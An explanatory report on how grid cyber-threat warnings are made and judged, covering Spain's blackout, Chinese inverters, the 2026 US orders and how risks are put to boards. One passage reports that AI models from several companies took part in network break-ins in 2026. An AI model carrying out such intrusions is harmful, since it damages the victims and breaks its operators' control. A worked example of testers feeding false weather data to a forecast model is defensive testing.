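The next day, Spain's grid operator said it had found no intrusion into its control systems. A judge still opened an inquiry into possible sabotage, which was reasonable because the operator had a stake in the answer. In June, the Spanish government reported that investigators had found no evidence of a cyberattack. The voltage had risen too high, power plants had disconnected to avoid damage, and each disconnection had pushed the voltage higher. A European panel of grid experts later confirmed this sequence.

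The grid operator and the power companies blamed each other for failing to control the voltage. Blaming a foreign attacker would have been convenient for both. Investigators found security weaknesses at some companies, but these hadn't caused the blackout.

Diagnosing the cause correctly mattered because the remedy depended on it. Spain's regulator changed the rules to let wind and solar plants do more to control voltage, and the grid operator kept more conventional plants running. Better detection of intruders would not have helped prevent a repeat.

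### Radios in Chinese inverters

In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. The story, reprinted by TechCentral, relied on two unnamed people who wouldn't name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. One said the devices amounted to "a built-in way to physically destroy the grid". The US Energy Department was calmer, saying such functions might not have "malicious intent" but buyers needed to know about them.

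pv magazine's *Hidden devices found in Chinese made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* (2025) told readers that it couldn't verify the report. The security expert Bruce Schneier called it "short on fact and long on innuendo" (Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*). But other versions sounded more certain than the original. ThaiCERT's *Suspicious Devices Found in Chinese-Made Inverters* (2025) wrote that investigations had "confirmed" the devices and called them "kill switches". Just Security's *Securing Solar* placed them in equipment "installed throughout the United States". A radio is only a kill switch if someone can use it to turn the inverter off, and Reuters couldn't establish how many inverters the experts had examined.

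Some of the people Reuters quoted would benefit from restrictions. One worked for SolarEdge, an Israeli company that makes inverters. A European manufacturers' group supplied the estimate that Chinese inverters are linked to more than 200 GW of European solar power, which Reuters compared to over 200 nuclear power plants. That is roughly true when every panel is in full sun, but switching off the panels at night would have no effect. Over a year, European panels produce about 12% of their maximum, against perhaps 80% for a nuclear plant, so the annual output of 200 GW of solar is closer to that of 30 nuclear plants.

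Patrick Miller, the former grid security auditor, gave Volts a more mundane explanation. Manufacturers buy generic circuit boards by the million, and the boards come with a radio, a modem or a slot for a SIM card whether or not the buyer needs them. Miller said this explained 99% of the cases he had seen. Someone could activate the parts later, but would also have to configure them and, for a cellular radio, supply a working SIM card. Miller said investigators had found some devices sending traffic through China, but he described that as a software problem, which utilities can address by inspecting code and isolating the equipment.

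Miller runs a security consultancy, and the episode was sponsored. But complicated new rules would probably bring his firm more work, so his opposition to a wholesale ban isn't obviously self-serving.

Manufacturers can often control their inverters over the internet, so an inverter can be dangerous even without a hidden radio. In November 2024, someone in China remotely disabled some solar inverters in the United States, which led to a dispute between two suppliers.

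The US government eventually acted, but on a somewhat different danger from the one Reuters had described. When news of a planned ban emerged in June 2026, Senator Tom Cotton said that relying on Chinese inverters "puts our entire electrical grid at risk", according to *US working on ban targeting Chinese energy inverters* (Ma, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper. The government's own task force was more cautious, warning of voltage problems in "the local distribution system", damaged equipment "and possibly a power outage", as quoted in projectfinance.law's *Foreign Inverter Ban*.

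On 28 July, the US communications regulator put foreign-made inverters on its list of equipment that threatens national security (FCC, 2026). New models therefore can't get the approval they need to be imported or sold. Electrek's *Trump weaponizes FCC to ban new foreign-made connected solar inverters* reports that the rule wasn't limited to Chinese companies, and that US factories were on course to meet only 40% of the country's solar and battery demand in 2027.

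Less than a month later, the regulator "significantly scaled back" the restrictions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (2026). The revised rule covers grid-connected inverters that contain remote communication parts or can accept them. Troutman Pepper Locke's *FCC Modifies Covered List Entry for Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) explains that the rule applies even if the manufacturer leaves those parts out. An inverter with an unused slot like those Miller describes could therefore be covered.

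Inverters that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit no longer count as foreign. Stoel Rives' *It Happened* had already noted that the original exemption depended on a commitment to American manufacturing "rather than on security". A radio with weak security is just as easy to attack if an American factory installs it, though the exemption may still be sensible industrial policy. The firm also found the rule's limits on firmware updates for existing inverters especially unclear. If those limits prevented manufacturers from fixing flaws, they would make the inverters less safe.

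Nineteen months after the Reuters story, there appears to be no public list of the manufacturers, models or numbers involved.

### AI break-ins and an emergency order

In July 2026, disclosures involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, revealed that OpenAI's products had played a part in a large cyberattack. *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense* (Mak, 2026) says that Anthropic and Meta reported similar break-ins by their own models in the following weeks. These reports are more credible than most warnings because they were embarrassing for the companies to admit. However, they did not describe attacks on the grid, and Mak names no utility among the victims.

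In August, OpenAI and dozens of other technology companies published an open letter warning that AI-enabled cyberattacks would become "far more widespread" in the coming months. They said hospitals and water treatment plants were among the services at risk, and called on industry and governments to cooperate in using AI for defence. An increase is plausible, given how quickly models have improved in tests, but the forecast will be hard to check because nobody has a reliable count of AI-enabled attacks.

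On 26 August, President Trump declared a national emergency over the security of the bulk power system. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) is about foreign equipment, although anyone following the news that month could have assumed that the emergency was about AI hackers. The order mentions AI only as one reason the country depends more on electricity, and its main cybersecurity concern is that foreign equipment "might have digital backdoors". It also calls the situation an "unusual and extraordinary threat". The president has to use those words to invoke the emergency law behind the order, even though they sound like an intelligence assessment.

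The word "ban" was also misleading. *Trump Bans More Power Equipment* (Martin, 2026) and *Trump bulk power equipment ban sparks industry pushback* (Bonner, 2026) both use it in their headlines, but explain that the order blocks a purchase only after the Energy Department finds that the equipment poses an unacceptable risk. The order targets suppliers tied to 24 countries, above all China, and excludes local distribution equipment. The department has until 24 December to publish the rules.

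According to Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026), the order also lets the energy secretary require owners to isolate, disconnect or replace equipment already in use, after considering whether secure replacements are available and how removal would affect reliability. Energy storage companies told Bonner that the order was too vague and that rules should depend on technical risk rather than country of origin. They have an interest in keeping a wide choice of suppliers, but their argument is sound, since country of origin alone doesn't show whether a particular device has a flaw.

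Meanwhile, OpenAI was describing a danger that its own models had helped to create and offering utilities its services as part of the remedy. It began discussing grid security with utilities on 20 July and invited security chiefs from a dozen large ones to its San Francisco headquarters that month. In early September it met companies that together serve more than half the US population to discuss Daybreak, its $1 billion cybersecurity initiative. On 9 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the idea of a partnership to utility executives in Colorado.

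### Who gains from a warning?

Nearly everyone who warns about the grid has something to gain, which is a reason to check their warnings against independent evidence rather than dismiss them.

| Who warned | What they stood to gain | What others could check |
|---|---|---|
| Panetta, 2012 | A new law and continued funding | Shamoon's damage, but not the unnamed intrusions into control systems |
| Rival inverter makers, 2025 | Fewer Chinese competitors | China's market share, but not the hidden radios |
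| OpenAI, 2026 | Business from utilities | The British government's tests of its models |
| CISA, 2026 | More staff and money | Published reports of intrusions |

In *The cyber security implications of a clean-energy grid* (Roberts, 2025), David Roberts, who hosts Volts, described the suspicion that such interests create. He recalled the FBI's director warning Congress about Chinese hackers while asking for more money. He also noticed that the reports always described hackers "preparing and lurking" and never described any damage.

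His guest Harry Krejsa, a former White House official, replied that causing damage would be an act of war, so China would wait until it needed to. This is plausible, but it would explain any number of years without an attack. The stronger evidence is that investigators have found intruders, as they did in Littleton, Massachusetts. Krejsa was also promoting his own paper, which argued that clean energy could protect the country from Chinese hackers.

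On the day Altman spoke to utilities in Colorado, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, warned a conference in Washington of potentially devastating attacks. MeriTalk reports that the agency was trying to rebuild its depleted workforce. The need for staff gave Andersen a reason to stress the danger, but the shortage is also a real weakness at the agency responsible for infrastructure security.

People who offer reassurance have interests too. A utility may want to avoid the cost of new equipment, and China's embassy wants to protect Chinese exports.

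### Which warnings were wrong, and which were exaggerated?

It helps to judge each claim separately, because whether a report is true doesn't determine whether its concerns are sound or its conclusions exaggerated.

| Episode | What was sound | What was wrong or unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Pearl Harbor | Hackers can cut power | Nothing has paralysed a whole country |
| Vermont | Russia was trying to get into US energy companies | The attack on the Vermont utility didn't happen |
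| Spain and Portugal | Some companies had weak security | A cyberattack didn't cause the blackout |
| Chinese inverters | Manufacturers can control many devices remotely | Nobody has shown publicly that the radios were there for sabotage |
| Summer of 2026 | AI models can break into networks by themselves | The threat to power supplies remains uncertain |

Investigators could check the two mistaken reports because they named a place and a time. The warning of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" has no date, so a speaker can repeat it every year without being proved wrong.

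### Did alarm lead to useful spending?

There is no good measure of how much these warnings achieved, because nobody can count the attacks that extra spending prevented, and in each case the warning was only one of several pressures.

The nearest thing to an experiment is an earlier equipment order, which President Trump signed in May 2020. Martin recalls that it took effect immediately without making clear what was illegal. Its effects were modest:

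- Some buyers briefly moved away from Chinese equipment, especially transformers and batteries.
- Investors made developers promise to pay for any replacements the government might later demand, and such clauses remain in many contracts.
- Some construction lenders began to require cybersecurity audits.

The government never fully implemented the order, and President Biden suspended it in early 2021. The audits may have improved security, but the contract clauses mostly determined who would pay for a future ban.

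Decision-makers can judge spending prompted by a warning by asking whether it would be worthwhile even if the feared attack never came. For the 2026 order, the Energy Department asked owners what they record about installed equipment, such as manufacturer, firmware version and any routes for remote access. A complete list would help a utility fix flaws in American equipment as well as Chinese. But replacing a sound transformer because of where it was made could use up a scarce spare and leave the grid more exposed to an ordinary failure.

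By the same test, NIST's framework was probably worth having, since it helps against common criminals as well as foreign governments. It is too early to judge the 2026 funding.

### From promising prevention to promising recovery

In 2012 Panetta said that his department was taking steps to stop cyberattacks "dead in their tracks", though he admitted that no system would ever be impenetrable. By 2026, American officials were telling the public to expect some attacks to succeed. "We are going to see an adversarial disruption of our critical infrastructure," Andersen said in June, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Andersen added that keeping everything online wouldn't be possible, and that operators should assume their telecommunications might fail.

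Volt Typhoon did much to change officials' minds. If skilled intruders can stay in a network unnoticed for years, a utility can't safely assume it has kept them all out. In a statement it has since archived, CISA called expecting disruption and building resilience "a national imperative". In May 2026 it launched CI Fortify, which gives operators guidance on keeping essential services running during an attack, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*.

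The change has a good practical case. The expected harm from outages is roughly their frequency times the number of customers affected times their duration. Suppose a utility has a 1% chance each year of an attack that cuts off 200,000 customers for 24 hours. The expected loss is 48,000 customer-hours a year, and halving either the probability or the duration saves 24,000. But if the measures that speed up recovery also shorten one storm outage of the same size by an hour each year, they save another 200,000 customer-hours a year. Some of these measures, such as keeping spare copies of control software, won't help after a storm, but trained crews and spare parts will.

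The new message has weaknesses too. Andersen gave neither a date nor a size for the disruption, so the forecast is almost as hard to test as Panetta's. People who hear that attacks are inevitable may also become fatalistic, or accept inevitability as an excuse from a utility that never changed its default passwords, even though such basic failures are still cheap to prevent.

Officials also have to decide who pays. Andersen preferred grants to new mandates, particularly for small water utilities that can't afford to comply. But limited money has to go to the most important sites first, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that several administrations have tried to list those sites with little success.

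One advantage of promising recovery is that a utility can test the promise, for example by disconnecting a substation's remote controls on a mild day and timing how long crews take to get the substation running by hand.

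## What helps non-specialists decide well about cyber risk?

There is reasonable support for putting a number next to words such as "likely", and for telling people what they can do about a danger as well as how bad it is. The evidence comes mostly from students, office workers and members of the public, and much of it concerns health, floods or foreign policy. None of the experiments described here tested a utility's board.

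### Who decides what

A finding about the grid can reach several kinds of people, each with a different decision to make.

| Audience | What they can decide | What they most need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Utility board | Whether to pay for a repair, switch a system off or accept the risk | What the repair costs and what loss it would prevent |
| Regulators who approve spending | Whether customers pay for the repair through their bills | Whether a cheaper measure would do as much |
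| Legislators | Which companies the rules cover and who gets grants | Which weaknesses the existing rules can't reach |
| Ministers | What to tell the public during an incident and what help to send | What investigators know so far and when they will know more |

It also helps to consider what each audience has the power to do. The International Society of Automation's *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) points out that regulators' rules typically bind the companies that own and run equipment, but not the suppliers that make it. A regulator who hears only that a supplier's model has a flaw may be unable to make the supplier fix it, but could order utilities to check the model's output if someone suggested it. This fits De Bruijn and Janssen's advice to adapt the message to each audience, although they didn't test that advice.

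### Warnings people can act on

Emma Stewart, a power engineer and former chief scientist of the association of America's rural electric cooperatives, thinks many warnings fail because they don't give people anything to do. If people can't act on a threat, "all we've really done is cry wolf", she says in Synack's *Emma Stewart on the future of grid security*, and they may ignore the next warning. She advises putting the immediate action first and the explanation after it. For example, a notice that foreign hackers are targeting controllers could begin "Take these controllers off the internet today", so that a small utility's only IT employee knows what to do.

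Protection motivation theory, from psychology, supports this advice. It holds that people judge both the threat (how bad it is and how likely to affect them) and their ability to cope with it (whether the remedy works, whether they can carry it out and how much time, effort or money it takes). The *Review of Behavioural Sciences Research in the Field of Cybersecurity* (2018), published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, covered 47 papers on security attitudes and behaviour. In these papers, beliefs about the threat predicted behaviour weakly or unreliably, while beliefs about coping had weak but more consistent effects.

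In one of the reviewed studies, Johnston and Warkentin gave people frightening information about spyware. People's intention to protect themselves rose slightly with their belief that the remedy worked (β = 0.21) and that they could use it (β = 0.19). A β of 0.2 means that a one-standard-deviation rise in the belief goes with a rise of a fifth of a standard deviation in the intention. Frightening people also had a drawback, because the more severe they thought the threat was, the less they believed they could do anything about it.

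Boss and colleagues measured what people did as well as what they intended. They gave business students either a mild or a frightening message about losing data and asked them to record their backups for eight weeks. The frightening message caused more fear, and students who felt more fear made more backups. In a second experiment, a more alarming pop-up about malicious software led more people to accept the offer to remove it, though not in every condition.

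Threatening employees with punishment may backfire. In a study by Herath and Rao, employees were more willing to follow security rules if they expected to be caught breaking them (β = 0.26), but less willing if they expected a severe penalty (β = −0.21).

Much of this research is poor. ENISA summarises a separate review of 688 publications on security behaviour, only a quarter of which met basic standards for survey research. Most measured what people said they did or would do.

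The evidence from health is stronger. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers on fear appeals, mostly about health, with more than 27,000 participants. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw the frightening message would be ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message also told people that they could protect themselves. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfired, which conflicts with the climate research that de Bruijn and Janssen cite. Fear can therefore be useful in a campaign to get millions of people to change their passwords, but it is less clearly useful to a board, which has to compare one danger with others.

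### Gain, loss or a short story?

In cybersecurity, researchers have also tested the kind of gain and loss wording used in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. One study found that people acted more safely after reading about the benefits of security, another found that warnings about losses worked better, and a third found no difference.

In *Impact of digital nudging on information security behavior*, Sharma, Zhan and colleagues (2021) asked 129 students whether they would download a media player from an unfamiliar site. Some saw a message about what they could lose by downloading it, some saw one about the benefits of staying safe, and some saw neither. Half also read a short story about someone who had suffered a similar attack. The table shows how many chose not to download, based on the published counts.

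| Message | Without the story | With the story |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 21 | 12 of 21 |
| Losses | 10 of 22 | 15 of 22 |
| Benefits | 10 of 21 | 11 of 22 |

The story raised the share who made the safe choice from 39% to 58%, more than chance would easily explain. The differences between messages were not statistically significant, but this result is weak evidence that wording doesn't matter. Across both columns, 57% of students who read about losses made the safe choice, compared with 40% of those who saw no message. An experiment of this size would fail to detect a real difference that large more often than not.

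Nobody can therefore say whether a board would respond better to a message about gains or one about losses. An engineer can avoid the problem by giving both the chance of a serious outage and the chance of avoiding one.

### Scenarios for regulators

The story's effect gives some support for explaining a risk through a short scenario. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* includes several written for discussions with regulators. In one, an operator called Jim coordinates customers' solar panels and car chargers. He uses a machine learning forecast of how much power a charging station can safely draw, and sets the limit on his AI assistant's advice. The forecast is wrong, so the station overloads the local line, which disconnects, and the neighbourhood loses power.

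The scenario is useful because it shows which safeguard was missing. Jim's software and the SCADA system weren't connected, so nothing compared his limit with live readings from the line. A regulator who has read it can ask whether utilities should have to make that comparison. The statement that "AI forecasts may be unreliable" doesn't suggest any particular rule. The failure in Jim's story also doesn't require a hacker, so the story doesn't encourage the regulator to think that better passwords would have helped.

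A good story can make an event seem more likely than it is. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of people to estimate the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and another group to estimate the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, although the Californian flood is only one of the floods that the first group should have counted. Each added detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to happen exactly as told. A scenario given to a regulator should therefore include an estimate of its likelihood.

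### What do exercises change?

Exercises let people experience a scenario instead of reading about it. Stewart took part in a series run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, on an island off New York. Participants had to restore a grid that had supposedly been without power for a month. She remembers the cybersecurity teams and the grid operators yelling at each other. The operators wanted to switch to manual control and restore power, but didn't understand that this would have triggered something that disabled the equipment.

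This warning is valuable because running the grid by hand is the standard response to a cyberattack, and it worked in Ukraine. A board that had seen this exercise might ask who has the authority to stop a manual restart. Stewart also doubts that operators will still be able to fall back on manual control in ten years, given how much automation is being added to the grid.

Her account is one participant's memory, though, and no controlled study appears to show whether taking part in this exercise or GridEx leads to better decisions. Exercises are good at revealing gaps in a plan, but the evidence on whether they change what executives later spend money on is largely anecdotal.

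### What does "likely" mean?

When Dan Jarvis called Iranian involvement "highly likely", he was using an official scale that ties such phrases to ranges of probability, which helps only if readers know the scale. *Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) reports that most intelligence agencies adopted similar scales after the intelligence failure that led to the 2003 war in Iraq.

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested this with 924 people, just over half of them Australian. Participants read eight statements from US intelligence reports and gave the range of probabilities they thought each statement meant. The researchers measured how far each range overlapped with the official one. For example, the American scale defines "very unlikely" as 5–20%. If someone answered 1–15%, the two ranges would share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together,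 an overlap of 53%.

The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% when the official range followed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". A link to a table of definitions, or a box that appeared when people moved the mouse over the word, helped much less. In an earlier study of statements about climate change, people opened the table only about one time in eight.

People did worst with "unlikely" and best with "very likely". This is a problem when describing attacks on the grid, because the most serious ones are usually the least likely.

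Other experiments support this. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* reports an experiment in which 1,202 people understood NATO's probability terms better when they saw the numbers, with or without the words. In the climate study, which used a different measure, adding the numbers in brackets raised agreement from 27% to 40%. Another approach is to redefine the words to match how people already use them. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) found that people understood such definitions better than the official ones.

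Even a range in brackets can be too wide for a spending decision. If an attack would cost $10 million, a 5% chance means an expected loss of $500,000 and a 20% chance means $2 million, yet both count as "very unlikely" on the American scale. A board deciding whether to spend $1 million on prevention needs a narrower estimate, or to be told that nobody can give one.

### Do numbers make people overconfident or cost trust?

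Officials sometimes avoid numbers because they fear that a figure will make a guess look scientific. *It Matters Whether Probabilities are Expressed in Numbers Versus Words* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2016) tested this on 407 national security officials, mostly senior military officers, and 3,017 members of the public. Participants read about decisions such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue in Syria. Those who saw probabilities as numbers rather than words were less willing to support the risky action and more willing to wait for more information, the opposite of what critics of numbers had predicted.

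The critics were partly right about the people who produce the estimates. Using numbers made participants more overconfident when they had to estimate probabilities themselves, and the least accurate were affected most. A utility that asks its engineers for percentages should therefore record the estimates and check later how often they were right.

Admitting uncertainty, which some fear will lose readers' trust, reduced it only slightly in five experiments by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues. The experiments involved 5,780 people and covered topics including migration and global warming, and one ran on the BBC News website. Trust barely fell when a report gave a figure with a range around it. It fell more when the report said vaguely that the figure might be higher or lower, but still not by much.

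In two experiments reported in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) found that forecasters who had given an event a low probability kept more credibility with numbers than with words if the event happened, and less if it didn't. The format made no difference for high-probability forecasts.

Collins and Mandel also found that words convey advice more clearly than they convey probability. "An attack is unlikely" and "there is some chance of an attack" could both describe a 10% chance, but the first sounds like a reason to do nothing and the second like a reason to prepare. An expert who gives a probability only in words may therefore be making the board's decision for it.

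Some ways of showing uncertainty confuse people. European food-safety officials tried a table that listed each source of uncertainty with plus and minus signs. Members of the public in a focus group thought the signs cancelled each other out, according to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*.

### How a risk matrix can mislead

Many boards see cyber risks on a coloured grid called a risk matrix. One side shows likelihood and the other impact, each sorted into bands, and a risk's position determines its priority. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that the method can put risks in the wrong order.

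Suppose a utility sorts likelihood into three bands, where band 1 is under 10% and band 3 is over 50%. For impact, it puts losses between $100 million and $1 billion in band 3. It then scores each risk by multiplying the likelihood band number by the impact band number.

| Risk | Chance per year | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of large transformers | 9% (band 1) | $900 million (band 3) | 3 | $81 million |
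| Ransomware in the billing system | 55% (band 3) | $101 million (band 3) | 9 | About $56 million |

Ransomware gets three times the score, although its expected loss is about a third smaller. The bands hide the difference between $101 million and $900 million. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) calls this range compression. Multiplying the band numbers makes it worse because they only show order, and an event in band 3 isn't three times as likely as one in band 1.

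The same thing can happen with an official standard. Krisper repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated with a matrix from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. The matrix rates the weekly leak higher, although the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week.

Cox also proved that a matrix can do worse than tossing a coin when the likelier events are less harmful, which is roughly the pattern for cyberattacks. For example, a simple matrix might count a chance above 50% as high and a loss above $50 million as high, with risks colored yellow if they are high on one measure and green if they are low on both. A 60% chance of losing $15 million is then yellow, with an expected loss of $9 million, while a 40% chance of losing $35 million is green, with an expected loss of $14 million. Among all risks whose percentage and loss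 in millions add up to 75, as they do for these two, every green risk has a larger expected loss than every yellow one.

### In defence of the matrix

Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, acknowledges that risk matrices are easy to use and intuitive, and that supporters often call them the only approach available. A small utility with no data on attacks can fill one in in an afternoon. Discussing the entries may be more useful than the finished matrix if it brings together an engineer who knows what a relay does and a manager who knows what an outage costs. A matrix also works well enough when one risk is both much more likely and much more harmful than another.

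Better design helps. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on flood risks with 2,699 people in Britain, where the government uses risk matrices to present national risks to policymakers. In the first, people correctly answered an average of 7.6 of 18 questions about comparing risks when shown a standard matrix and 7.2 when shown a paragraph of text, a difference that could be chance.

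In the second experiment, each band represented a risk five times as large as the one below. When the researchers labelled the bands 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5, the average score rose from 7.6 to 10.4. That is a large improvement from changing only the labels, although people still got many answers wrong.

Colour-coding risks can also distort decisions. Researchers at Cambridge University's Winton Centre found that people preferred actions that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that people who were good with numbers were the most likely to do so. A board might therefore pay to move a risk from just inside red to just inside yellow, when the same money would buy a larger reduction within the red area. The centre recommends leaving out colour when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.

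### What dollar figures add, and where they fail

Even a well-designed matrix doesn't show a board whether a repair is worth its price. *The Elephant in the Risk Governance Room*, from ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, gives the example of spending $1 million to turn a red risk yellow. The directors can't judge whether that is good value because the colours don't correspond to amounts of money.

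ISACA suggests a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance of losing more than any given amount. If the two risks in the table are independent, the utility has a 59% chance of losing at least $100 million in a year, a 9% chance of losing at least $900 million, and a 5% chance of suffering both losses, for a total of just over $1 billion. Directors can compare these figures with the company's insurance and cash. They may worry more about the larger risk than its expected loss suggests, since losing $900 million might bankrupt the utility even if losing $101 million would not.

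The weak point is the source of the 9%. If it is an engineer's guess and the true probability could be anywhere from 2% to 20%, the expected loss is between $18 million and $180 million. Krisper recommends simulating thousands of possible outcomes from such ranges, which keeps the uncertainty visible. But the results are no more reliable than the guess they are based on, and a board shown a smooth curve may not realize this.

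Rough numbers can still make the disagreement more precise. Sabotage has the larger expected loss if its chance is above about 6%, because 6.2% of $900 million is roughly $56 million. The experts only need to agree on whether the chance is above or below 6%. If they can't, the board knows that the ranking is uncertain, which it would not have learned from scores of 3 and 9.

The Federation of American Scientists' May briefing for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, includes questions to ask anyone who proposes a policy. Two that suit this situation well are "What evidence would change your mind?" and "Do you expect it before the time to act runs out?" If a $50,000 test of the transformers' protection would settle most of the argument within a month, the board should probably pay for it before ranking anything.

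### One finding, described three ways

Suppose a utility's managers allow testers to feed its demand model temperatures that are three degrees too high. The forecast for the next morning falls by 300 MW, and the planners accept it until the testers tell them. The utility carries 600 MW of reserves. All the figures here are invented, apart from the price of emergency power, which matches Santee Cooper's. An alarming report to the board might read:

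> Hackers could plunge our customers into darkness on the coldest morning of the year. Our AI forecast has a critical vulnerability, and our own staff didn't notice when testers exploited it. We must act now.

A reassuring one might read:

> Testers found an issue with the weather data behind our demand forecast. We know of no attacker who has used it, it gives no access to our control systems, and our reserves are twice the size of the error.

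A more useful version is longer:

> We ask the board to approve $60,000 a year for a second demand forecast that uses our own thermometers. False weather data can make our main forecast about 300 MW too low. It would affect planning for the next day but give no access to the control systems. We estimate a 1–5% chance per year that someone will falsify the data on a day cold enough to matter. We have low confidence in that range because we know of no such attack on any utility. An ordinary fault in the weather feed caused a similar error once in the past ten years. Whether the cause is an attack or a fault, we would expect to spend about $1.8 million on emergency power over six hours. We estimate a less than 0.1% chance per year that customers would lose power as a result, though that could rise once we learn how many neighbouring utilities use the same feed. Until the second forecast is running,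 planners will compare the feed with our thermometers on every freezing day.

Nobody has tested these three versions on a board, so their effects are a matter of judgement. The alarming one makes action seem urgent but doesn't specify what to do. The directors might order the planners to stop using the model, which would avoid a rare error but bring back the older method's daily errors. They might also buy whichever security product a vendor offered them most recently. If it only detects intruders on the utility's network, it won't detect false temperatures that arrive through the supplier's normal feed.

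After hearing the reassuring version, the board would probably note the finding and go on to the next item. Each statement in that version is true, but it doesn't mention the $1.8 million or that the planners didn't notice. Directors who learned of either later might well feel misled.

With the third version, the board can compare the expected losses with the price of the second forecast. An attack has an expected cost of $18,000 to $90,000 a year, and a faulty feed adds $180,000 if it happens once in ten years. If the second forecast prevented only half of these losses, it would save at least $99,000 a year for $60,000. But the case for buying it depends mostly on the faulty feed, and one incident is weak evidence of how often such faults happen. If they happen once in 30 years, the expected saving is only $39,000 to $75,000 a year, and a board could reasonably decide to keep the thermometer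 check and not buy the second forecast.

The same facts would need a different opening request for a state regulator, because a regulator could order every utility in the state to report which weather feed its forecast uses. A utility can't easily collect that information on its own.
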